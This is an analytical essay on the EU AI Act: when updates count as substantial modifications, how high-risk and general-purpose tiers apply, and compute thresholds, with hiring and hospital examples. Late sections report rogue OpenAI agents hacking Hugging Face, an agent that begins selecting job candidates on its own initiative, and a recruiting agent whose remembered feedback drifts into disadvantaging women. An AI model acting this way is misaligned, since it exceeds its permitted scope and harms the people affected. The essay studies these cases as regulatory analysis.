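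Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. A provider can exempt a listed system that it judges to pose no significant risk, for instance because the system only does preparatory work. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people, which generally include tools that score job applicants.

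### The test in Article 3(23)

A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

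The definition of substantial modification requires a change to the system, so even severe drift does not meet it without an update. If the first Epic sepsis model had been subject to these rules in April 2020, the surge in alerts would not have been a substantial modification. The provider would have had to detect the surge through post-market monitoring and correct the model if it no longer complied.

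The second condition makes the first assessment the baseline for every later decision. The more future changes a provider describes in that assessment, the fewer will count as substantial.

In the third condition, "affects" covers improvements as well as declines. Almost any retraining affects at least one requirement to some degree, if only accuracy, so a literal reading would make nearly every unplanned update substantial. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) suggests concentrating on new functions that bring new risks and on significant effects on performance, bias or robustness. These effects can also come from changes outside the model, such as loosening a filter on the system's outputs or cutting back human review of its decisions, which may not involve any code.

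A change of purpose meets the third condition even if the system performs exactly as before.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same customer. This may take less work than the first assessment, because the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product law, does not require companies to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. A notified body assesses high-risk medical software, but for most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system.

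The same article has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The exception adds little for a locked model with planned updates, since planned changes already fall outside Article 3(23). It matters more for an adaptive model, because the provider cannot know exactly what the model will learn. The provider can set limits, such as a minimum accuracy, and Schnurr reads the exception as covering only changes that stay within them. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that a maker of hiring software would approve its own plan.

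Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a customer, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system. The Omnibus specifies that it must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But Schnurr finds no clear duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the modification, so the original provider could lose its legal role without knowing it.

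### The hiring tool

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a set profile of skills. The vendor has assessed the tool for that purpose. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, although the vendor never trained or tested the tool on such data. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends whom to consider.

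Schnurr thinks the retailer's changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, so the intended purpose has changed, and the new data and video feature may also affect accuracy and bias. Because the retailer made the changes, it would become the provider and would have to manage the tool's risks, write its technical documentation, assess its conformity and monitor it in use.

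Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves it open whether each is substantial. The answers depend largely on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment:

| Change | Made by | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for every job the company advertises | Retailer | Did the assessed purpose cover only entry-level shop jobs? |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Did the vendor plan for retraining and limit its effects? |
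| New score weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer, using the vendor's settings | Did the vendor test those settings? |
| A newer general-purpose model underneath | Vendor | Did the vendor plan for replacement models? |

Schnurr assumes that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial modification but considers expansion within a single use ambiguous. In the example, there is a good case for calling the expansion substantial, because the vendor assessed the tool against a profile for entry-level shop jobs, and results for shop assistants are a poor guide to how well it ranks accountants.

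Even retraining on the same kind of data can change how the tool treats different groups. If the model learns from who got hired, its new training data will partly reflect its own earlier rankings. Applicants from a group that the tool ranked low would rarely have been hired, and the next version could learn to rank that group low again. A vendor that planned for retraining would need to tell the retailer how to check for this.

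The new settings are awkward because the model stays the same. Suppose two groups of applicants have average scores of 60 and 57, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10:

| Cut-off | Group 1 shortlisted | Group 2 shortlisted | Group 2's rate as a share of group 1's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 61% | 6 points |
| 55 | 69.1% | 57.9% | 84% | 11 points |

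Lowering the cut-off makes the tool fairer to group 2 if fairness is measured by the ratio between the two rates, but less fair if it is measured by the gap. Whether the change affects compliance could therefore depend on which measure the vendor used. The vendor would struggle to argue that the change was unforeseen, since it supplied the controls. A careful vendor would test the whole range of settings or limit customers to the range it had tested.

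The replacement model is the hardest change to plan for because the vendor cannot test it in advance. A useful plan would specify the tests that any successor must pass, much as the FDA expects. Without such a plan, the swap in Schnurr's example looks like a substantial modification because it significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The vendor would remain the provider and would have to do the new assessment.

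### Tests based on added risk

Under the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new only if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, defines a substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act. But Schnurr describes draft Commission guidance under which the test is whether an update creates new risks or increases existing ones, for example by opening a new line of attack or making a known attack more likely or more damaging. The Commission has since issued practical guidance on the law, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

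If unplanned retraining made the hiring tool more accurate for every group and added no new risk, the Blue Guide would not treat the result as a new product, but the AI Act's wording could, because the retraining affected accuracy. The Act's recitals link its definition of substantial modification to the older product-safety concept, which supports a more lenient reading. That reading would spare harmless improvements, but the vendor would usually decide whether its own update was harmless.

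### The hospital chain

Schnurr's other main example involves four AI systems from different vendors in one hospital. Each has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give during surgery and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and uses tighter alarm thresholds for those same patients.
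- System D helps staff allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's predictions.

System A's vendor recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But Systems B and C now receive risk ratings that differ from those their vendors tested with, and either could perform worse even though nobody has modified it.

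For example, suppose System A used to rate 300 of every 1,000 elderly patients as high-risk and now rates 200 that way. System C will apply looser thresholds to the 100 patients no longer rated high-risk. If 10 of those 100 deteriorate, and System C catches 90% of such cases with tight thresholds but only 70% with loose ones, it will miss three patients instead of one. It may also raise fewer false alarms about the other 90. Nobody has asked the hospital whether it accepts this trade-off, though it might.

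Schnurr finds it unclear where the substantial modification lies in such a chain, or who is responsible for it. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers. Here the hospital connected the systems, so System C's vendor may have no contract with System A's. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but System C's vendor may not know that System A has changed. The Act provides little guidance on how companies should notify one another.

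The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain. Before installing the update, it could run recent patients' records through both versions of System A and compare System C's resulting alarms. That would catch the problem in the example, but it takes staff and data that small hospitals often lack. The Act's definition does not help much, because it applies to one system at a time. Kolt and colleagues criticize risk tiers in general for the same reason.

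Doctors also have to adjust to the new version. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses updates after which even expert users cannot explain why the same input produces a different output. A surgeon who has learned that System A overstates the danger for fit 80-year-olds may be used to discounting its ratings, and after the recalibration that habit could lead the surgeon to dismiss a correct warning. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that many updates can change how far people should rely on a system without requiring a new assessment. They propose telling each group of users only about changes large enough to matter to its work, because announcing every update would be overwhelming.

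### Planned changes and broad assessments

The Act requires the technical documentation to contain "a detailed description" of predetermined changes and of the measures that will keep the system compliant, but it does not define how detailed. One vendor of hiring software might write "periodic retraining on new applications". Another might specify the data, the reasons for retraining, the tests and the largest acceptable shift between groups. Only the second description would let an inspector check whether an update followed the plan.

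There is a case for keeping the law general, because it covers products as different as exam-scoring software and surgical robots, and detailed statutory rules would date quickly. Schnurr wants guidelines to supply the detail through general criteria, worked examples and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, with numerical thresholds where feasible. This approach seems sensible, but providers won't know exactly which changes count until the guidelines are published.

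Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider. A vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants could have its assessment cover any job, any weights and annual retraining. Its customers would then be much less likely to become providers by accident, which would be a selling point. But a very broad assessment could cover later changes that deserve a new assessment.

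In principle, broader claims require more evidence, because the provider has to show that the system complies across everything it claims. This requirement is a good safeguard for medical software, where a notified body can refuse a claim that goes beyond the evidence. It is much weaker for hiring software, where the vendor decides whether its own evidence is sufficient and a national authority may not examine the file until something has gone wrong.

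### Staying below the line

A company could also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of men and 30% of women when the vendor assesses it, and each retraining lowers the figure for women by one percentage point. No single step looks significant, but after six retrainings the tool shortlists 24% of women, four-fifths of the rate for men. This is the hiring equivalent of bio-creep, and it could happen even if the company isn't trying to avoid the rules.

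Schnurr suggests that periodic checks could catch a series of minor updates that together amount to a substantial modification. Like the FDA's comparisons, these checks would have to compare the system with its original version. Schnurr warns about the extra burden, but much of the evidence should already exist because providers must document and monitor their systems.

Schnurr generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that providers don't delay improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold. The concern about delayed improvements is still reasonable, and Gerke and colleagues raised it about the FDA in 2020.

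Providers can also avoid the threshold through testing. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, it allows such testing under a separate procedure with a test plan, registration, informed consent and other safeguards. Software companies often test updates by giving some users the new version. If the hiring vendor did this with one applicant in ten, it might call this research, while an authority might consider it the release of a modified system. Schnurr asks the Commission to clarify the boundary.

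A provider could avoid the rule by deciding that its system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. Authorities can overturn that decision under Article 80, but only if they find out about it.

Nobody knows how common this will be, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Companies' behaviour under other laws offers some guidance, but the AI Act's threshold is vaguer than most. That makes it harder to design around, and harder for an honest company to know whether it has complied.

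### When a changed system is still the same system

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the substantial modification rule depends on a philosophical judgement, because someone has to decide whether an updated system is still the same one. The paper's example is emergency-department software that sorts patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how the software explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many of the clinicians think it is a new system that needs a full assessment.

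Ferrario would settle the matter by comparing three things before and after the changes:

- what the system is for;
- the commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
- how well the system meets those commitments overall.

The emergency software has the same function, but the new fairness constraints and explanations change its commitments. Unless the provider planned these changes in advance, they probably make it a different system on Ferrario's account, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

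The comparison is a useful checklist, but it still needs a threshold. If a system had to perform at exactly the same level to count as the same system, every small improvement would create a new one. Any tolerance requires someone to decide how much change is too much, which the Act leaves open. A regulator can also ask which parts of the original evidence the update has made unreliable and require new tests for those parts, as the Blue Guide's rule on repeat testing allows, so it may not need a theory of identity.

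Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test of its own for whether two systems are the same at a given moment, a question that is harder to avoid when several versions are in use at once. This matters for products like the second Epic sepsis model, because each hospital could train its own copy. If a European provider sold such a product, it would need to know whether one assessment covered every copy and whether a fault at one hospital counted as evidence about the others. Ferrario recommends that providers state intended purposes precisely enough to test and report performance in a standard form, which would at least make the copies comparable.

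### Medical devices under two laws

Under EU device law, a manufacturer generally needs its notified body's approval for a change that could affect a certified device's safety, performance or conditions of use. System A's recalibration is meant to improve performance, so it could need approval even though the vendor planned it. Device law has no express counterpart to the AI Act's exception for planned changes. Under current rules, once the AI Act's requirements apply, the notified body will check compliance with them as part of its device assessment.

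The European Commission's December 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would bring medical device law closer to the FDA's approach. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that a manufacturer can make without notice, changes that require notice but not prior approval, and changes that require prior approval. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a change control plan. RAPS reports that such plans could cover changes to AI software. Baker McKenzie expects some delay before manufacturers benefit, because notified bodies would first have to revise their procedures and contracts.

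According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the proposal would also amend the AI Act by moving the device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. For products under Section B, the AI Act's classification rule still applies, but Articles 25 and 43 and most of the Act's duties do not. A diagnostic program could therefore remain "high-risk" in name while device law determined when an update needed review. The Omnibus already moves partly in this direction by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law and similar laws protect people well enough to limit duties under the AI Act.

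The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must first agree on a final text. Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its position on 8 December.

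The German testing association TÜV-Verband welcomed progress on the reform in *Medizinprodukte*, a statement issued the same day, but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave safety gaps. It would prefer lighter and cheaper checks as a reward for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Testing companies have a commercial interest in how many checks the law requires, but the association's alternative would also reduce testing for some manufacturers.

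### The 2027 and 2028 deadlines

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

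Under Article 111, if a high-risk system is already on the market on the cut-off date, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification. The 2024 text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to start, and the Commission's Omnibus proposal tied it to the new starting dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't been changed.

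The exemption has a sensible purpose, since companies could not have built older products to meet rules that did not yet exist. But it also gives them a reason not to update those products. Suppose two vendors sell similar hiring tools before the cut-off. One leaves its model unchanged, and its rankings get worse as the job market changes. The other retrains its model and, if the change is significant, has to meet every requirement for a high-risk system, so its costs are higher than the first vendor's.

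Planning ahead may not help the second vendor much. An older hiring tool has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no approved list of planned changes that could cover the retraining. The vendor could voluntarily carry out a full assessment, but that would involve most of the work the exemption was meant to spare it. Customers may still push vendors to update, especially if they worry about discrimination claims, which do not depend on the AI Act.

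Medical device law already creates a similar incentive. Manufacturers can keep selling some older devices under certificates from the previous law for a limited time, as long as they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. Regulators have published guidance on which changes are significant, with a flowchart and software examples. Schnurr recommends this guidance as a model for the AI Act.

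The European Commission has made more progress on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems than on guidelines for substantial modification. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, and took comments until 23 June, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). The guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans, which would leave providers of hiring software three months to use them before the rules apply.

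## General-purpose models, assistants and agents under the EU AI Act

A general-purpose assistant fits badly into risk tiers based on purpose because it has no single purpose. An employee can use the same chatbot to plan a holiday and to compare job applicants, and only the second use appears in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The rule on substantial modification is little help because, as Schnurr points out, general-purpose systems usually have no assessed version to compare changes against.

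The Act distinguishes between a model, such as a large language model, and a system, which is the product people use. Whoever turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. Models have a separate tier that depends on their capabilities.

### Who decides what the system is for

Under Article 25(1)(c), a person or company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. They have to carry out a conformity assessment, even if the software has not changed.

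It is less clear whose intention counts. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that users define the intended purpose of a general-purpose system, because they determine its specific use.

Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026, high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. The system would then be high-risk from the start, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's marketing promoted it.

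Suppose a vendor's terms forbid using its assistant for hiring, but its website shows a recruiter asking it for the five best candidates. Under the draft, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system. If the vendor removes the example and excludes hiring in all its materials, a customer that uses the assistant to rank applicants becomes the provider instead. The software and its use are the same in both cases, but the vendor's materials determine who has the provider's duties.

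Vendors therefore have good reason to exclude high-risk uses. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company ruled out high-risk uses in its usage policy, added technical limits on them, and concluded that it was not the provider of a high-risk system. The technical limits would help its case under the draft.

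Excluding high-risk uses also reduces a vendor's duties to its customers. Schnurr notes that a vendor's duty to help a customer that becomes a provider no longer applies if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The customer may then have to document a system that it cannot inspect. The Act's rule on agreements with component suppliers contains no such exception, so Schnurr finds it unclear whether the vendor would be free of all obligations to help.

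The guidelines were still a draft in late November 2026. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for finalizing them. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may matter more for companies that build on other companies' systems. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from the draft's more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

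### The exemption for minor and preparatory tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), if its intended task meets at least one of four conditions:

- It is a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for instance by polishing a text.
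- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly. The list is exhaustive, so a provider cannot argue that its system is harmless for some other reason. The system must not materially influence the decision, and it must not profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's performance, reliability or behaviour.

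The draft's employment examples show where the Commission would draw the line:

| What the system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Organises the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | Exempt |
| Chooses the qualifications as well | High-risk |
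| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Outside the listed use |

Having a person approve the result does not lower a system's risk tier. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so this oversight cannot also exempt a system from the high-risk category.

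A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Customers can check the database to see whether a provider has claimed the exemption, but the entry does not show whether the claim is right. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### A recruiting tool and a staff assistant

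In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool combines a job description and a batch of CVs with a prompt the company wrote, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. The company becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c). It cannot use the exemption, because the ranking influences who gets an interview and involves profiling. It has the same duties as if it had built the tool from scratch, even if writing the prompt took only an afternoon.

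In the next example, a company licenses the same system as an assistant for all its employees, including those in HR. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider.

The draft guidelines help classify the individual tasks. A table of each applicant's degrees and years of experience, copied accurately from the CVs, resembles the exempt database. If an employee types one more sentence asking the assistant to add a column showing how well each applicant fits the job, the output becomes an evaluation, which the Commission would treat as high-risk.

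Summaries fall between presenting facts and evaluating people, because the assistant chooses what to leave out. If it shortens a two-page CV to five lines and drops the explanation for a two-year career break, the recruiter sees an unexplained gap. The assistant has given no score or recommendation, yet it may have affected the decision. The Commission's distinction does not address this kind of selection.

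Even if a task is high-risk, Article 25(1)(c) applies only if someone has changed the system's intended purpose. One employee's prompt probably does not change what the whole company intends. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of proportionate rules. But a high threshold would reward companies for not finding out what their staff do. A reasonable middle course would be to look at the company's own conduct. If it gave HR a standard prompt for ranking applicants, or knew about the practice and let it continue, it would be a provider. If it banned the practice, trained its staff and checked that they complied, one employee's breach would not make the company a provider.

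Schnurr raises the same question about a university where lecturers use the assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade by hand. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Lecturers never give the assistant a student's answer, but if a sample solution is wrong and the lecturer doesn't notice, students who answered correctly will lose marks.

These uses can also develop gradually. Staff might first ask for summaries, then comparisons and eventually a shortlist of candidates, without anyone deciding to use AI for hiring. Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to cover this. A company that checked its assistant's classification only when it bought the licence would miss the change.

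### When the assistant acts by itself

In Schnurr's last variant, the vendor adds planning and external tools to the assistant, which makes it an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that plans, uses external tools and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. The Act has no legal category for agents and applies the same rules to them as to other systems.

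Suppose a manager tells the agent to fill a vacancy. The agent searches the company's files for past applicants, reads their CVs, picks five and invites them to interview. A tool built to evaluate candidates in this way would be high-risk. But the vendor sold a general assistant, the company never deployed it for recruitment, and the manager may not have known that it would choose the candidates itself. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

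The draft guidelines solve part of this problem. The Commission would assess connected AI systems as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A vendor could not avoid the high-risk tier by having one agent extract data from CVs, a second compare the data with the job description and a third send the invitations. The first and third tasks might be exempt on their own, but they would lose the exemption as parts of a hiring process.

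However, this rule applies only if the linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. It therefore works better against a vendor that deliberately splits up a hiring tool than against an agent that starts hiring on its own initiative. In the second case, the Commission could still rely on its broader position that a general-purpose system is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Vendors would respond by excluding those uses in writing, which would mean little if the agent could still open the applicant files.

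Some vendors already offer agents but exclude high-risk uses. Endal and colleagues describe one, Unique AI, a Swiss company whose agents help banks and insurers with work such as investment research and customer identity checks. On its lawyers' advice, Unique AI regards itself as a distributor in its most common arrangement with clients. If a bank later used one of these agents to assess whether individuals could repay a loan, the use would be high-risk, and the bank would probably become the provider.

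### The tier for models with systemic risk

The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of how the models are used. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Systemic risks are those that come from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole.

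The Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would reach this threshold in about 12 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

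The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its results in capability tests, its number of users, how autonomously it can act and which tools it can use. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, so a model can also move down a tier.

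The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. If the developer later fine-tunes the model by training it further on selected examples, the result is another version of the same model. A new pre-training run produces a new model, even if the developer keeps the product name.

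The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the total computation used for pre-training and further training before release. If a developer uses 9×10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2×10^24 for further training, neither stage reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.1×10^25 does. The developer then has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date across later versions.

A company that builds on the model may face a different outcome. If a hiring vendor moves to the latest version, the Commission may regard the old and new versions as one model, even if the resulting change in rankings is a substantial modification of the vendor's product. The Act classifies models and systems separately, so a small, old model can power a high-risk system, and a model with systemic risk can be used for low-risk tasks such as writing poems.

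### The one-third rule

The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that happens, the Commission uses one-third of the computation that went into training the original:

line for the modifier = training compute of the original model ÷ 3

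If a company fine-tunes a model that was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold for becoming its provider is 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune that uses 10^22 FLOP reaches only a thousandth of that, so the company would not normally become the provider.

A common rule of thumb shows what these numbers mean in practice. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from:

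training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 3×10^25 FLOP. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP would cover about 3.3 billion tokens, already far more text than most companies have. A company would need about 3.3 trillion tokens, a third of the original training data, to reach the threshold.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines set fallback thresholds for modifiers that do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23.

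| Original model | Training compute | Line for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3×10^25 | 10^25 |
| With systemic risk, ten times larger | 3×10^26 | 10^26 |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | about 3.3×10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model | Unknown | about 3.3×10^22 |

The rule can therefore be stricter for a company that doesn't know the original figure. Such a company would be above the threshold if it used 5×10^24 FLOP to modify the first model, while a company that knew the figure and used the same amount would be below it.

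The line also rises with the size of the original. A company could add 5×10^25 FLOP of training to the second model and stay below the line, even though a fifth of that would put a new model in the systemic-risk tier. The rule is based on the assumption that the same amount of training changes a large model less than a small one. That is plausible for general ability, but 5×10^25 FLOP spent entirely on hacking could greatly improve that one dangerous skill.

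Endal and colleagues explain that when a modifier crosses the threshold, its basic documentation duties cover only the modification. Schnurr adds that, under the Act's recitals, a company using its own modified model purely internally may avoid a model provider's duties, unless the model has systemic risk, the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or that process affects people's rights.

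### How well compute measures change

Training compute has advantages as a threshold. It is a single number that developers can estimate before training begins, because they have to reserve and pay for the chips. Two people with the same records should get roughly the same answer, but they would be much less likely to agree on whether a model's capabilities have changed "significantly". A regulator could compare a developer's figure with its chip use and electricity bills.

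In practice the EU relies mainly on developers' own compute figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter in which three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these figures. Endal and colleagues note that modifiers may be unable to work out the original model's compute without the developer's help.

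The larger weakness is that many changes in behaviour require little or no training:

- Tools. A chatbot with access to a payment system could send money to a fraudster, where previously it could only have written a bad answer.
- Prompts and filters. The recruiting tool in Schnurr's example needed only a prompt, and loosening a filter takes no training either.
- Longer reasoning. Many models solve harder problems if they work through more steps before answering. For the 500-billion-parameter model above, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 10^15 FLOP and one of 50,000 tokens takes 5×10^16. None of this counts as training.
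- Small fine-tunes. A company could teach the model its hiring preferences with 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That would take about 3×10^19 FLOP, or three millionths of the line.

According to Endal and colleagues, the Commission recognises this limitation and therefore calls its threshold indicative. A change that uses little compute could still make a company the provider if its effects were significant enough. But the Commission expects few modifiers to become providers, and a company far below the threshold has little incentive to check whether it is an exception. Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, whom Endal and colleagues cite, focus instead on the type of change. They would regard fine-tuning, changes to a model's core architecture and manipulation of its parameters to defeat its safeguards as substantial. Their approach captures small but dangerous changes better, though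 it would also cover many harmless fine-tunes.

The compute rule misses new tools and prompts, but this is only partly the rule's fault, because these are changes to the system and the purpose-based tiers are supposed to cover them. Those tiers do cover such changes to the recruiting tool, but Annex III does not list every dangerous use. Nannini and colleagues classify coding agents, which write, test and deploy software, mainly under the Act's transparency rules and the EU's separate cybersecurity law. If a coding agent gained access to outside networks, it could do much more damage without becoming high-risk under the Act. The Act's main protection would then be the model developer's duty to assess systemic risk.

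Uuk reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many happened and what the companies changed in response. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cited the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents as the kind of international incident that is likely to recur. The model tier gives the Commission a reason to ask such questions, but the Commission could not have predicted the agents' behaviour from a compute figure. Compute is useful for deciding which developers to examine closely, though it is a poor measure of how much an update has changed a model's behaviour.

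### Behaviour that shifts while an agent runs

Agents can also change without any new training, prompt or tool. Nannini and colleagues call this "runtime behavioral drift". Even when the underlying model stays locked, an agent may keep notes from earlier tasks, learn from examples in its current conversation and adjust its plan based on the results of its actions.

Suppose a company runs a recruiting agent that remembers feedback. A manager turns down three applicants who happen to have career breaks, and the agent saves a note that this manager prefers continuous employment. It then ranks other applicants with career breaks lower, which is likely to disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children. Nobody has released an update, so a provider that tests only new releases would not notice the change.

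The Epic sepsis model drifted because its patients changed while its formula stayed the same. Here, the agent's stored notes are part of the system, so there is a better argument that the system itself has changed. Under the Act, the question is whether the provider anticipated the adaptation in its first assessment or whether it amounts to a substantial modification. A provider that had planned for the agent to remember managers' preferences might argue that the plan covered the new ranking. An authority could reply that the provider had never assessed the effect on women.

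Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its provider cannot trace its drift. The reasoning is fairly strong. A provider has to show that its system remains accurate, keep logs and enable people to oversee it, which it can hardly do without knowing how the agent's behaviour has changed since the assessment. The conclusion does not rule out adaptive agents, as long as the provider can follow what changes and why.

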